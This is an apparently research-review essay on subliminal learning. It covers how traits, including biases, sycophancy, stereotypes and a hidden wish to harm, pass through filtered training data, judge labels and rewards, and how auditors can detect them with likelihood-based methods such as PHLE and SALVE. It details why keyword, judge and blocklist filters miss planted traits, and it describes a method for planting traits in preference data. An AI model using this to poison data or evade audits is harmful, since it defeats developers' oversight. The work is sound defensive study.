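*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge could predict the bias of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after training. The four datasets were meant to make the model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Human annotators and language models had already screened the text for any connection with the target. The keyword search and the judge were baselines for the paper's own method, which uses the model's activations. The table shows the predictions and how often, in per cent, the trained model named the target.

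| Target | Keyword prediction | GPT-4o prediction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| New York City | 0 | 0 | 75.8 | 3.4 |
| Reagan | 0 | 0 | 9.4 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 11.2 |

The experiment shows that data can pass keyword and judge filters and still change a model's favourite leader almost completely. The zeros mean that the filters found nothing. They are not serious estimates of the final rate, because the model already named Reagan 9.4% of the time before training. They are also partly a result of the design, since the data had already passed a keyword and judge screen, and data that passes one such screen will usually pass another. The experiment therefore does not measure how many traits these filters catch in unscreened data.

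The New York result is harder to interpret. The preference fell sharply after training on the biased dataset, but it also fell to 0.8% in a control model trained on normal data. The preference was 2.6 percentage points higher with the biased dataset than in the control, which is weak evidence of transfer.

Wang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on secure and insecure code, then measured how often it gave unsafe responses to adversarial prompts. A reviewer would reject the insecure code and accept the secure code. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after training on insecure code, and to 47.85% after training on secure code. The difference between the two datasets may be chance, but a review of the code would not have predicted which one raised the rate more.

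Number lists contain very little meaning for a judge to assess, so prose is a fairer test of judging by meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, researchers filtered a biased teacher's paraphrases in two stages. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95. They then discarded any that contained a word associated with the animal, which for dolphins included "sea", "swim" and "fins". GPT-5-mini checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%, mostly for clumsy wording or small errors.

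The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher did. The same comparison showed a gain of 11.1 points for eagles and 2.1 to 3.6 points for wolves, elephants and owls. The confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between datasets or training runs, so the three small gains could be ordinary differences between students.

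The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase negative sentences about their favourite animal, such as claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of the animals do not explain the increase. A sentiment check would have classified the dolphin dataset as hostile to dolphins, even though the student trained on it learned to prefer them.

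Word counts over the whole dataset showed differences, but not ones a reader could interpret. The word "decide" appeared 29 times in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases of neutral sentences and once in the neutral teacher's. With thousands of words to compare, some large ratios will appear by chance. Each dataset also contained about ten paraphrases of every source sentence, so a few sentences could account for all 29 uses.

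*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* describes a test of a public blocklist of 403 profane and otherwise sensitive terms. The student models learned from their teachers' next-token probabilities, and the filter removed every listed term that was a single token from the training objective, 55 tokens in total. The teachers favoured five toxic tokens on the list. The students received no direct training on these five tokens, but all five became between 1,000 and 100,000 times more probable.

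The filter failed because it left related tokens in the data. Of the 40 tokens most closely related to each toxic token in the model's output weights, the list blocked between one and five. As the student learned to give the others a higher probability, the toxic token's probability rose too. Madl chose the five toxic tokens because the list omitted most of their related tokens, so the test shows that a real blocklist can fail but not how often it will. The size of the increase also doesn't establish how often a student would write the word, since a token with a starting probability of one in ten million would reach only 1% after a 100,000-fold rise.

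The same experiment with brand names shows the practical effect more clearly. Students trained with the brand's own token removed gave that token an average probability of 0.40 across ten brands. In free text, they named the brand in response to every neutral prompt tested, while the untrained model never did. For number and animal words, the effect was almost as strong when the student saw only the teacher's most probable token at each position, so it does not depend on access to the full probabilities.

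When a trait is a way of behaving, there are fewer telltale words for a filter to remove. Madl trained a Gemma teacher to agree with users' false claims, then removed words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the student's training objective. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Removing up to a thousand tokens that best predicted agreement or disagreement did not eliminate the transfer. The prompts still contained factual claims, so the data was related to the trait, but a search for words of agreement in the training targets would have found none. Data-level filters have also failed against deliberate poisoning.

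### When the signal is in a judge's choices

In all these cases, the biased model wrote the training data. Developers also use language models as judges to compare or score another model's answers, and then train that model on the results. A biased judge can pass on a trait without contributing any text.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a Qwen model with no assigned preference write five continuations for each number request. A second copy of the model acted as the judge. It scored each continuation c by how much a prompt declaring love for an animal raised its probability:

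Δs(c) = log p(c | animal-loving prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers trained the first model on up to 30,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They trained another student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control on the choices of a neutral judge. The table shows the change in preference for the judge's animal, in points relative to the control, when the students chose from five animals.

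| Judge's animal | Original labels | Swapped labels | Gap between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The two students in each row saw the same number lists, all written by a model without the trait. A filter that reads only the lists would have to classify both datasets the same way, but for cats and lions the datasets moved the students in opposite directions.

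Each comparison can carry up to 4.3 bits, because the judge made an ordered choice of two continuations from five, which has 20 possible outcomes. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, which counts only the label once the pair is fixed. Their second round of training widened the gap when students imitated the preferred answers but narrowed it with DPO. For lions, the gap grew from 2.3 to 3.7 points with imitation and shrank from 13.2 to 9.6 with DPO.

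The evidence that labels carry a judge's preference is much weaker when the judge states its choice in words, as most judges do. When only a prompt gave such a judge its preference, the student trained on the original labels favoured the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. These figures would have been well above 50% if the labels had carried the preference. The main experiment also isolated the trait by subtracting the neutral score, which ordinary judging does not do.

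Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score instead. Their students were a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with one to two billion parameters. Each student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a preference for one animal scored each list by its log-likelihood. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given its preference by a system prompt or fine-tuning.

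The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The student makes eight attempts at a prompt, and each reward rᵢ becomes an advantage relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. Let B be the student's preference for one animal over another. To first order, a training step changes it in proportion to

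Σ Aᵢkᵢ, where kᵢ = ∇B · ∇log p(attempt i)

If kᵢ is positive, making attempt i more probable also strengthens the preference. The trait therefore transfers if the judge's animal raises the scores of attempts with a higher kᵢ. The judges favoured certain surface features. They gave invented words higher scores when the words shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal.

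Kim and Choi paired every run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal. They tested 48 combinations of student, type of list, pair of animals and way of giving the judge its preference. Two failed a validity check on their lists before any judge scored them. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a false discovery rate of 5%, so about one of the 17 is probably a false alarm. One more narrowly missed that threshold. Six of these 18 used lists of numbers.

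The researchers also split the reward into the part both judges shared and the part that differed between them. In two combinations, they tried removing only the part that differed, and transfer disappeared in both. This is good evidence that the judge's preference caused the effect.

The effects were small. A typical transfer score of 0.035 means that the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by a factor of about 1.07 between the paired students. In four of the Llama combinations that showed transfer, the student's choices of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. But when they repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions appeared in the students' answers. The student had written all of its own training text, so a developer looking for the cause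 would have to examine the judge.

### Why datasets cannot be cleared one at a time

A developer who combines data from several sources may want to approve each source separately. That is safe only if adding harmless data cannot make the rest more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it does.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. During training, a system prompt openly asked for this behaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, should teach the model to link the behaviour with the request and avoid it elsewhere. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training.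 When the researchers added harmless examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a standard evaluation would have found almost nothing.

A second experiment produced a larger effect with number lists. The teacher, instructed to answer in German, wrote all its lists for a user with one particular name. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also contained lists that a neutral model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the teacher's lists alone did not have this effect.

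Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. Suppose the student can attribute the trait to the task, such as continuing a list, or to a cue, such as the name. In the suspect data, the two always occur together, so the data determines only the sum of their coefficients:

β_task + β_cue ≈ 1

Any split fits equally well. Training tends to favour small changes to the model, which the regression represents with a penalty:

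aβ_task² + cβ_cue²

The task affects the whole format of the request and answer, whereas the cue is one small detail. Clarke and colleagues therefore assume that attributing the trait to the task is much cheaper, so a is much smaller than c. Minimising the penalty gives

β_cue = a / (a + c)

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the cue receives about 3% of the trait. Ordinary questions do not involve the task, so the student seems unaffected even when the cue is present.

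Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so a large β_task fits them poorly. Training can then fit the suspect examples only by raising β_cue, which makes the trait appear in ordinary conversation whenever the cue does. The suspect examples have not changed, but the added clean examples show that the trait goes with the cue rather than the task.

The regression is a simplified account, and it doesn't explain why some suspect datasets pass on a trait without any clean data. The language-model experiments used two fairly small models and mostly LoRA. The misalignment figures come from three runs per setting, each measured at its worst point in training, so they probably overstate the final rates. Clean data can also reduce transfer. Clarke and colleagues note that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues nearly eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher.

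An auditor therefore needs to test the mixture that the developer will use, because mixing datasets may weaken a trait or strengthen it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising details that identify each example's source, such as templates or tags, before combining datasets, but they have not tested whether this prevents the effect.

### What questions to the student can miss

Questioning the finished student avoids some of these problems, because it measures behaviour directly and accounts for the whole training mixture. Its main limitation is that the auditor must think of the right question. When asked about a favourite leader, the Qwen model answered Reagan 98.4% of the time, but questions about favourite animals would probably have revealed nothing. Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE for this reason. They argue that the most dangerous trait is one that nobody has specified,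 since an auditor who knew what it was could test for it.

Broad, open-ended questions make an unexpected trait more likely to show, but they do little to reveal a trait that depends on a cue. In the German experiment, an auditor could have asked thousands of questions in every subject and received only English answers. If the cue were one of 1,000 equally likely first names, and the auditor added a random one of these names to each of 500 questions, the chance of using the right name at least once would be about 39%.

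A moderate rise in misaligned answers would not stand out the way a single German answer would. Distinguishing a rate of 15.7% from one of 4.3% takes about 105 answers from each model by the sample-size formula given earlier, and all of them must be given under the right prompt. A similar prompt can reveal part of the effect. When Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention reward hacking, the model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. An auditor who knows which system prompts, names and formats occur in the training data should include them in the questions.

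A model can also have a hidden aim but no opportunity to act on it. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave an Olmo model a system prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user. In the same prompt, Amram told the model that the situation offered no opportunity to do so, and that it should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed any answer that contained suspicious words or that a judge could distinguish from an ordinary assistant's reply.

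Amram then gave two language models the candidate system prompts and asked them which assistant had written each answer. Even with evidence from 30 answers combined, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. The Olmo model that had written the answers scored 0.36, so it tended to choose the wrong assistant. The answers did contain a signal, because scoring the same text by its likelihood under the two system prompts gave an AUROC of 0.94.

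These results come from a model with a hidden prompt, not from a student model that had acquired a trait. The model was also instructed to behave well, so there was probably no misconduct to find. In separate tests that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, a judge rated its answers harmful no more often than those of the model without the prompt. But the classifiers had an advantage that an auditor often lacks, because they were given the exact wording of the hidden prompt and only had to choose between two options.

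### What reading does catch

Other traits leave traces that a careful reader can see. Amram also had the Olmo model answer the dilemmas with a prompt declaring love for owls. Even after filtering, 56% of the remaining answers used the first person, compared with 4% from the model without the prompt. Words such as "love" appeared in 6.5% of answers, compared with 0.5%. By the same sample-size formula, fewer than ten answers from each model would usually be enough to notice the difference in first-person use.

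A reader would still need ordinary answers to the same questions for comparison, and use of the first person does not suggest owls. Providing the candidate prompts helped one of the classifiers. With 30 answers, the Olmo model perfectly separated the owl-loving source from the ordinary one, but GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. Amram suggests that the Olmo model may have associated these differences in wording with a love of owls.

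Filters are also good at removing open statements of a trait, which would otherwise teach it directly. Removing direct references can weaken transfer without stopping it. In one of Madl's experiments, the probability of a favoured word reached 0.93 when the student trained on the teacher's full output, compared with about 0.53 when the word was missing from the training objective.

The share of examples that a filter rejects can also be useful evidence, but a developer who keeps only the cleaned dataset loses it. Amram's word filter removed 48% of the owl-loving model's answers because they mentioned animals, nature or trains, but only 2% of the ordinary model's. An auditor with both figures would have good reason to distrust the first source, including the answers that passed. Rejection rates are much less informative when the teacher's task gives it little room to mention the trait openly.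 In the paraphrasing experiment, the first judge accepted 84.8% of the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of neutral sentences and 87.2% of the neutral teacher's.

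## Testing a dataset by how likely each suspected trait makes it

If a trait shaped a dataset, a model given a description of the trait should assign the data a higher probability than a model given none. An auditor can therefore test data without understanding the signal in it. In the invented example above, a teacher wrote 747 in 1.2% of positions and a neutral model wrote it in 1%. Each 747 adds log(0.012/0.010), or 0.182 nats, of evidence for the teacher, and each other number adds 0.002 nats for the neutral model. In the teacher's own data the two almost cancel, leaving an average of 0.0019 nats for the teacher per list of ten numbers. Over 10,000 lists that comes to about 19 nats, which makes the data more than 100 million times as probable under the teacher as under the neutral model.

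With real lists, nobody knows which numbers to count or in what context. An auditor using a language model doesn't need to know, because the model assigns a probability to every token given everything before it. The auditor has the model score the same text twice, each time after a different description of the author.

### The log-likelihood ratio

Let x be an answer to a request q, and let A and B be two hypotheses about who wrote it, each with its own description h. The log-likelihood ratio of the answer is

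Λ(x) = log P(x | h_A, q) − log P(x | h_B, q)

and the evidence from k answers is the sum

Λ_k = Λ(x₁) + Λ(x₂) + … + Λ(x_k)

A positive total favours A, and a negative total favours B. If the two probabilities are those of the true sources, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, no other test detects more cases at the same false positive rate. To match that detection rate, an auditor would need the teacher's weights and the exact wording of its prompt. Practical tests approximate one or both.

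### Persona-header likelihood evaluation

Amram calls one such approximation persona-header likelihood evaluation, or PHLE. The scoring model is a base model, which here means one that has finished pretraining but has had no training as an assistant. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a short description of the assistant under each hypothesis. For owls, the description mentions that the assistant loves them, thinks about them constantly and fills its answers with that love.
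2. Build a plain transcript from a line announcing dialogues with an AI assistant, the description, the user's request, and the label that opens the assistant's turn.
3. Compute the probability of the answer as the continuation of this transcript, counting only the answer's tokens.
4. Do the same with the other description and subtract.
5. Add up the differences over answers to different requests.

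The procedure uses no training or labelled examples. It is based on the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author during pretraining, and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. If that is right, the base model should already be able to predict, to some extent, how an author who loves owls would continue a list of numbers.

Amram tested PHLE on number lists and on the filtered answers to everyday dilemmas described in the previous section, all written by an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for telling two sources apart. The teacher's likelihoods, computed with the real system prompts, show how much signal is available. The last column gives the higher score of the two prompted classifiers, GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model.

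| Sources compared | Material | PHLE, 1 answer | PHLE, 30 answers | Teacher's likelihoods, 1 answer | Better classifier, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls / loves trains | Numbers | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls / loves eagles | Numbers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Loves owls / no prompt | Numbers | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Hidden wish to harm / no prompt | Prose | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
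| Hidden wish to harm / hidden wish for friendship | Prose | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

PHLE's clearest advantage was on the hidden wish to harm, which neither classifier detected. It distinguished owls from eagles in number lists only slightly better than asking did.

Its weakest result in the table, owls against no prompt, matters most in practice, because an auditor usually wants to know whether the teacher had any trait at all. The teacher's likelihoods scored 0.97 from a single list, so the signal was present, but the base model picked up little of it. The header for an ordinary assistant describes it only as reading messages and replying, which may be a poor description of how Olmo normally continues a list. The same header worked well on prose, though, so the difficulty seems specific to numbers. For the two hidden wishes, PHLE could not separate number lists. Its AUROC was 0.52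 with thirty lists, and neither classifier did better.

The scoring model doesn't have to come from the teacher's family, which is useful to an auditor who has no access to the teacher. For the hidden wish to harm, a Qwen base model scored Olmo's answers with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. Qwen's chat version reached only 0.61, even though it had the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because they learn from similar text, while assistant training differs more between developers. Scoring across families worked less well on the harder comparison between the two hidden wishes, where the Olmo base model reached 0.68 on Qwen's answers.

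### Why thirty weak clues make a strong one

A simple model explains how 0.62 becomes 0.96. Suppose the scores from both sources follow normal distributions with the same variance, and their means lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a d of about 0.43. Adding k independent scores multiplies the distance between the means by k but the standard deviation only by √k, so the separation becomes d√k:

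AUROC for k answers = Φ(d√k / √2)

For owls against trains, this model predicts 0.83 with ten lists and 0.95 with thirty, and Amram's experiment gave 0.84 and 0.96. For owls against no prompt, it predicts 0.71 with thirty lists, and the measured value was 0.70. The weak result is therefore what a weaker clue should produce, and the model predicts that about 270 lists would raise it to 0.95.

With thirty lists, the test has an AUROC of 0.95, and the two means are 2.4 standard deviations apart. It still misses about half of the owl-loving sources if the auditor sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 lists, the means are 4.3 standard deviations apart, and the test catches about 98% of those sources at the same false positive rate. These figures assume that the auditor fixes the number of lists in advance. Checking a running total repeatedly requires a stricter threshold.

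Summed over a dataset of 10,000 lists, almost any real difference would be decisive. But if a score leans slightly in the wrong direction on each answer, adding more answers makes the test more likely to give the wrong verdict. This happened to the prompted classifiers on owls against no prompt, where their AUROCs with thirty lists were 0.02 and 0.21. Reversing their verdicts would have raised these to 0.98 and 0.79, but an auditor would need labelled examples to know to do so.

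### What a high score is evidence for

A large total in favour of "loves owls" over "ordinary assistant" does not show that the author loved owls. Amram scored each pair of sources under descriptions meant for other pairs. The eagle and train descriptions each separated the owl-lover's prose from ordinary answers about as well as the owl description did. The test was more specific for the hidden wish to harm, where the animal descriptions separated the two sources at close to chance.

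Headers that describe a vague suspicion have the same problem. A header describing an assistant with an unspecified hidden intention separated the would-be harmer from the ordinary assistant with an AUROC of 0.95, but it also separated the owl-lover perfectly, although the owl prompt contained nothing hidden. When the harmer was compared with the owl-lover, the Olmo base model nearly always rated the owl-lover as the one with a hidden intention (AUROC 0.01). Such a header mostly detects that the author had some special instruction.

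Comparing specific suspicions with each other is better, but an approximate guess can be enough to start with. In one run on number lists, the owl header separated owls from trains with an AUROC of 0.91, a bird header with 0.85, and headers about dogs or animals in general with 0.72 to 0.73. An auditor could begin with broad categories and narrow them down, although on prose every animal header worked about equally well.

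The auditor can also score many candidates and pick the one with the highest total. With six possible prompts, PHLE chose correctly 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. Both prompted classifiers did no better than guessing, largely because they favoured "no prompt" for most answers. The candidates must not include a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gives that description the highest probability whichever chat model wrote the text, and the auditor would therefore find no hidden trait in any model.

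The wording of the header matters less than the strength of the trait. Rewording the headers for owls against trains left the AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 with thirty answers. But when Amram gave the Olmo teacher a milder prompt, which declared only a fascination or a favourite animal, the AUROC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.77. In all these tests, the prompt stated the trait openly to the teacher. A trait that a model acquired through training may leave a different trace, and no published test of PHLE has covered such a trait.

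### Reading the total as a probability

An AUROC describes how well a score ranks cases with known answers. An auditor with one dataset of unknown origin needs to know what a particular total means. If Λ were the true log-likelihood ratio and both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A would be

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Λ))

so a total of 3 nats would mean 95%. Amram checked this by fitting a slope a and an offset b:

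P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aΛ + b)))

A trustworthy score has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. PHLE's slopes for single answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically about 0.3, which turns a 95% probability into 71%. Totals over thirty answers could also have a nonzero offset. For prose about owls and trains, the slope was 0.35 and the offset 3.5, so trains became the likelier explanation only when the total was below about −10 nats. An auditor who chose trains whenever the total was negative would do so far too often.

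An auditor who can query the model suspected of generating the dataset can correct this. The auditor gives that model each description as a system prompt, collects answers from both versions, scores them, and fits a and b. Amram measured the benefit with log-loss, which is 0.693 for a coin flip and lower for better predictions. For the hidden wish to harm, the log-loss over thirty answers fell from 2.12 to 0.35, close to the best achievable value of 0.30. Corrections fitted on other comparisons were unreliable. One fitted on owls against eagles gave a log-loss of 0.90 on the harm comparison, which is worse than a coin flip.

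This was a favourable case, because the calibration answers came from the same model and prompt that were under suspicion. An auditor who has only a file of text can't do this calibration.

### Using a selection method as a screen

Another way to set a threshold is to compare the suspected trait with many irrelevant ones. The idea grew out of a method for planting traits. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an approximation called log-linearity:

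log p(r | s, q) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(q, r)

The vector ψ depends only on the system prompt s, while φ depends only on the request q and the response r and is roughly the same in different models. Training on many responses that a prompt makes more probable should therefore move a model in the direction of that prompt, even if the model never sees the prompt.

Their method, logit-linear selection, applies this to existing preference data, in which each request has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. It scores each pair by how much the prompt strengthens the model's preference:

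w = [log p(r⁺ | s, q) − log p(r⁻ | s, q)] − [log p(r⁺ | q) − log p(r⁻ | q)]

Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the student some of the behaviour the prompt describes. The score is again a log-likelihood ratio, but here it is used to select data that fits a chosen trait rather than to test an existing dataset for a suspected one.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, turned the score back into a test. Their datasets came from teachers prompted with a social stereotype, and filters had removed every reference to the group concerned. For each response, they measured how much the stereotype, used as a system prompt, raised its log-probability. They then repeated this with 20 control sentences of the same grammatical form. The controls for "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous" included "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". With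 w̄ as the average over the dataset, the test statistic is

z = (w̄ for the stereotype − mean of the 20 control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages

The screen flags a dataset when z is above 3. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with the stereotype about Muslims, five of six with one about Black people, three of six with one about poor people, and one of six with one about men as leaders. It flagged more of the creative writing datasets (9 of 12) than of the code datasets (6 of 12). The stereotypes that passed most strongly to students were generally the easiest to detect.

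The test raised no false alarms on twelve clean datasets, but this is weak evidence because it is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 22%. Cho and colleagues calculate that z should exceed 3 in fewer than 0.5% of clean datasets, assuming that the stereotype behaves like another control sentence. In their neutral datasets, however, z averaged about 1.2 instead of zero and was positive in eleven of the twelve, which suggests that the assumption is wrong. Sentences about people may suit stories better than sentences about volcanoes do, so control sentences about other groups of people would be a fairer comparison.

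The neutral and biased datasets also differed in more than the prompt. The neutral datasets were all creative writing by unmodified models, whereas the biased data came from teachers that Cho and colleagues had first fine-tuned to weaken their safety training. That fine-tuning could have caused some of the alarms.

Each model in this experiment scored its own data. When a model from another family did the scoring, z rose for every sentence and reached 6.15 on neutral data. PHLE still succeeds across families because its AUROC compares two sources on the same questions, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. The error does not cancel out in the screen, which compares one dataset with a fixed threshold.

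### Finding the prompt without a suspect

Each of these tests requires an auditor to suspect a particular trait first. An auditor who has no trait in mind can use SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, which searches for the system prompt that best explains the data and writes it out in words.

The search has a target because, in theory, a prompted teacher's data identifies its prompt. Let s* be the teacher's prompt, and let L(s) be the average of −log p(y | x, s) over requests x and the teacher's answers y. Then

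L(s) − L(s*) = average over x of KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. It equals the average log-likelihood ratio per answer between the true prompt and an alternative. Two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same output distribution, so with enough data the true prompt will almost always have a higher likelihood than any alternative.

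The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data sampled from the teacher's full distribution, and a scoring model identical to the teacher. The experiments only partly met these conditions because the teacher's sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens and a filter checked the format. The proof also doesn't show by how much the true prompt scores higher than the others.

Trying every possible prompt is out of the question, so SALVE approximates the search in three stages:

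1. It trains a soft prompt, a block of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt's tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make the dataset as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The result works as a prompt but corresponds to no readable text.
2. It puts the soft prompt in place and asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. Often the model describes the trait, but it may also fall back on a phrase about being a helpful assistant.
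3. It makes this step more reliable with a beam search. The model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE tries each extended prompt as a real system prompt on 256 training examples, keeps the four that fit best, and repeats this for up to twelve rounds.

The developers tested SALVE on number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. They compared it with established prompt-optimisation methods. OPRO has another language model propose prompts and shows it their scores, while GCG and GBDA use gradients to search for strings of tokens. Like SALVE, LARGO trains a soft prompt and has the model describe it, but it alternates between the two steps instead of using a beam search. In the table, a lower loss means a better fit, and the last column shows how often a model given the recovered prompt named the animal.

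| Prompt | Loss on held-out lists | Runs that named the animal | Model then prefers the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's real prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – | 5% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

Four other variants of the token-search methods also never named the animal. The difference between 18 and 17 is too small to be meaningful, so the success comes from what the two methods share, which is having a model describe a soft prompt. GBDA's prompts fit the data almost as well as LARGO's but were gibberish, so a good fit alone is not enough to identify the trait.

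OPRO's failure resembles that of the prompted judges on other datasets. Its optimiser, GPT-5.4-mini, was given sample lists and scores but proposed only generic instructions about continuing sequences. When the teacher was instead told to write numbers using only the digits 6 and 7, a rule visible in the data, OPRO recovered the rule in all five runs.

The search can also return a fluent prompt that describes the wrong trait. For the owl data, LARGO's best-fitting prompt described an assistant inspired by the beauty of cats. An auditor should therefore run the search several times and treat agreement between runs as part of the evidence. The recovered prompts can then serve as hypotheses for a likelihood test on data the search did not use.

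### A test on real preference data

Number lists from a prompted teacher are close to the ideal case for SALVE. A harder test used preference data that no teacher had written for the purpose. The researchers applied logit-linear selection to 740,000 existing pairs, using a small OLMo model to score them, and kept the 25,000 that best fitted a prompt for flattery or for malice towards humans. Students from several model families picked up the intended behaviour when trained on these pairs. SALVE then searched for the prompt that minimised the preference-training loss in each of five models, with three runs per model.

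A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and a judge checked whether any guess matched the real trait. Each prompt's score was its success rate over ten repetitions. For flattery, ten of the fifteen prompts scored 0.6 or more and the other five scored 0.1 or less. All three runs succeeded in two of the models, but only one of the three did in each of Llama and Qwen. For malice, at least one run also scored highly in almost every model.

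The control was a random sample of 25,000 pairs from the same pool. None of the fifteen prompts recovered from it scored above zero for malice, and only two did for flattery: a generic welcome message (0.1) and an empty prompt (0.4). The auditing model apparently named flattery fairly often when it had five guesses and no information. A moderate score for a common fault such as flattery is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator should report how often the auditing model guesses the trait from an empty prompt.

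These controls are more informative than a comparison between animals would be, because they show what SALVE returns when the data has no planted trait. But they cover only one source of data. Real datasets contain strong ordinary features, such as a subject or a house style, and a single prompt may describe those first.

### When the alarm sounds but no trait passes

SALVE also recovered the teacher's animal from datasets that hardly affected the student. Students based on two Llama models barely changed their preferences after the usual LoRA training, yet the prompts recovered from their data usually named the right animal. PHLE gave a similar result on text written by students. Amram trained students on the answers of the model with the hidden harmful goal. These students behaved no worse than control students, but PHLE still separated their answers from the control students' with an AUROC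 of 0.94.

Whether these alarms count as false positives depends on what the auditor wants to know. Both methods detected something real about the source of the data, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to trust a supplier. But in a fair test of transfer, datasets must be labeled by what students learn from them, so the same alarms would count as errors.

A trait may also fail to transfer because of how the student is trained. SALVE's developers suspected that ordinary LoRA training is badly suited to learning the equivalent of a new system prompt. When they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, the Llama students acquired preferences that they had barely shown before. Training only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, also increased transfer. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports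 that transfer increases with the adapter's rank for preference pairs chosen by the log-linear score, the reverse of the trend for number lists.

So if a dataset raises an alarm but the trait doesn't transfer, a developer who has tested the data with a fixed training recipe need not reject it. A publisher should treat the alarm as a reason to withhold or replace the data, because its users will choose their own recipes.

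### Mixed data, trained teachers and cost

Mixing lists from different sources quickly weakens the likelihood ratio. If a tenth of the lists come from the owl-loving teacher, the average shift per list is a tenth as large, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many lists for the same AUROC. For owls against trains, the number rises from 30 to 3,000. Most training datasets are big enough, but a constant error of 0.04 standard deviations per list would then be as large as the signal. Scoring each source separately avoids much of this loss when records show where each list came from.

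SALVE's developers tested mixtures directly by replacing part of each animal dataset with neutral numbers. As the proportion of biased data increased, the recovered prompts began to name the animal at about the same point as the student began to prefer it. The result is encouraging for data the student can learn from, but it comes from four animals and one Qwen model.

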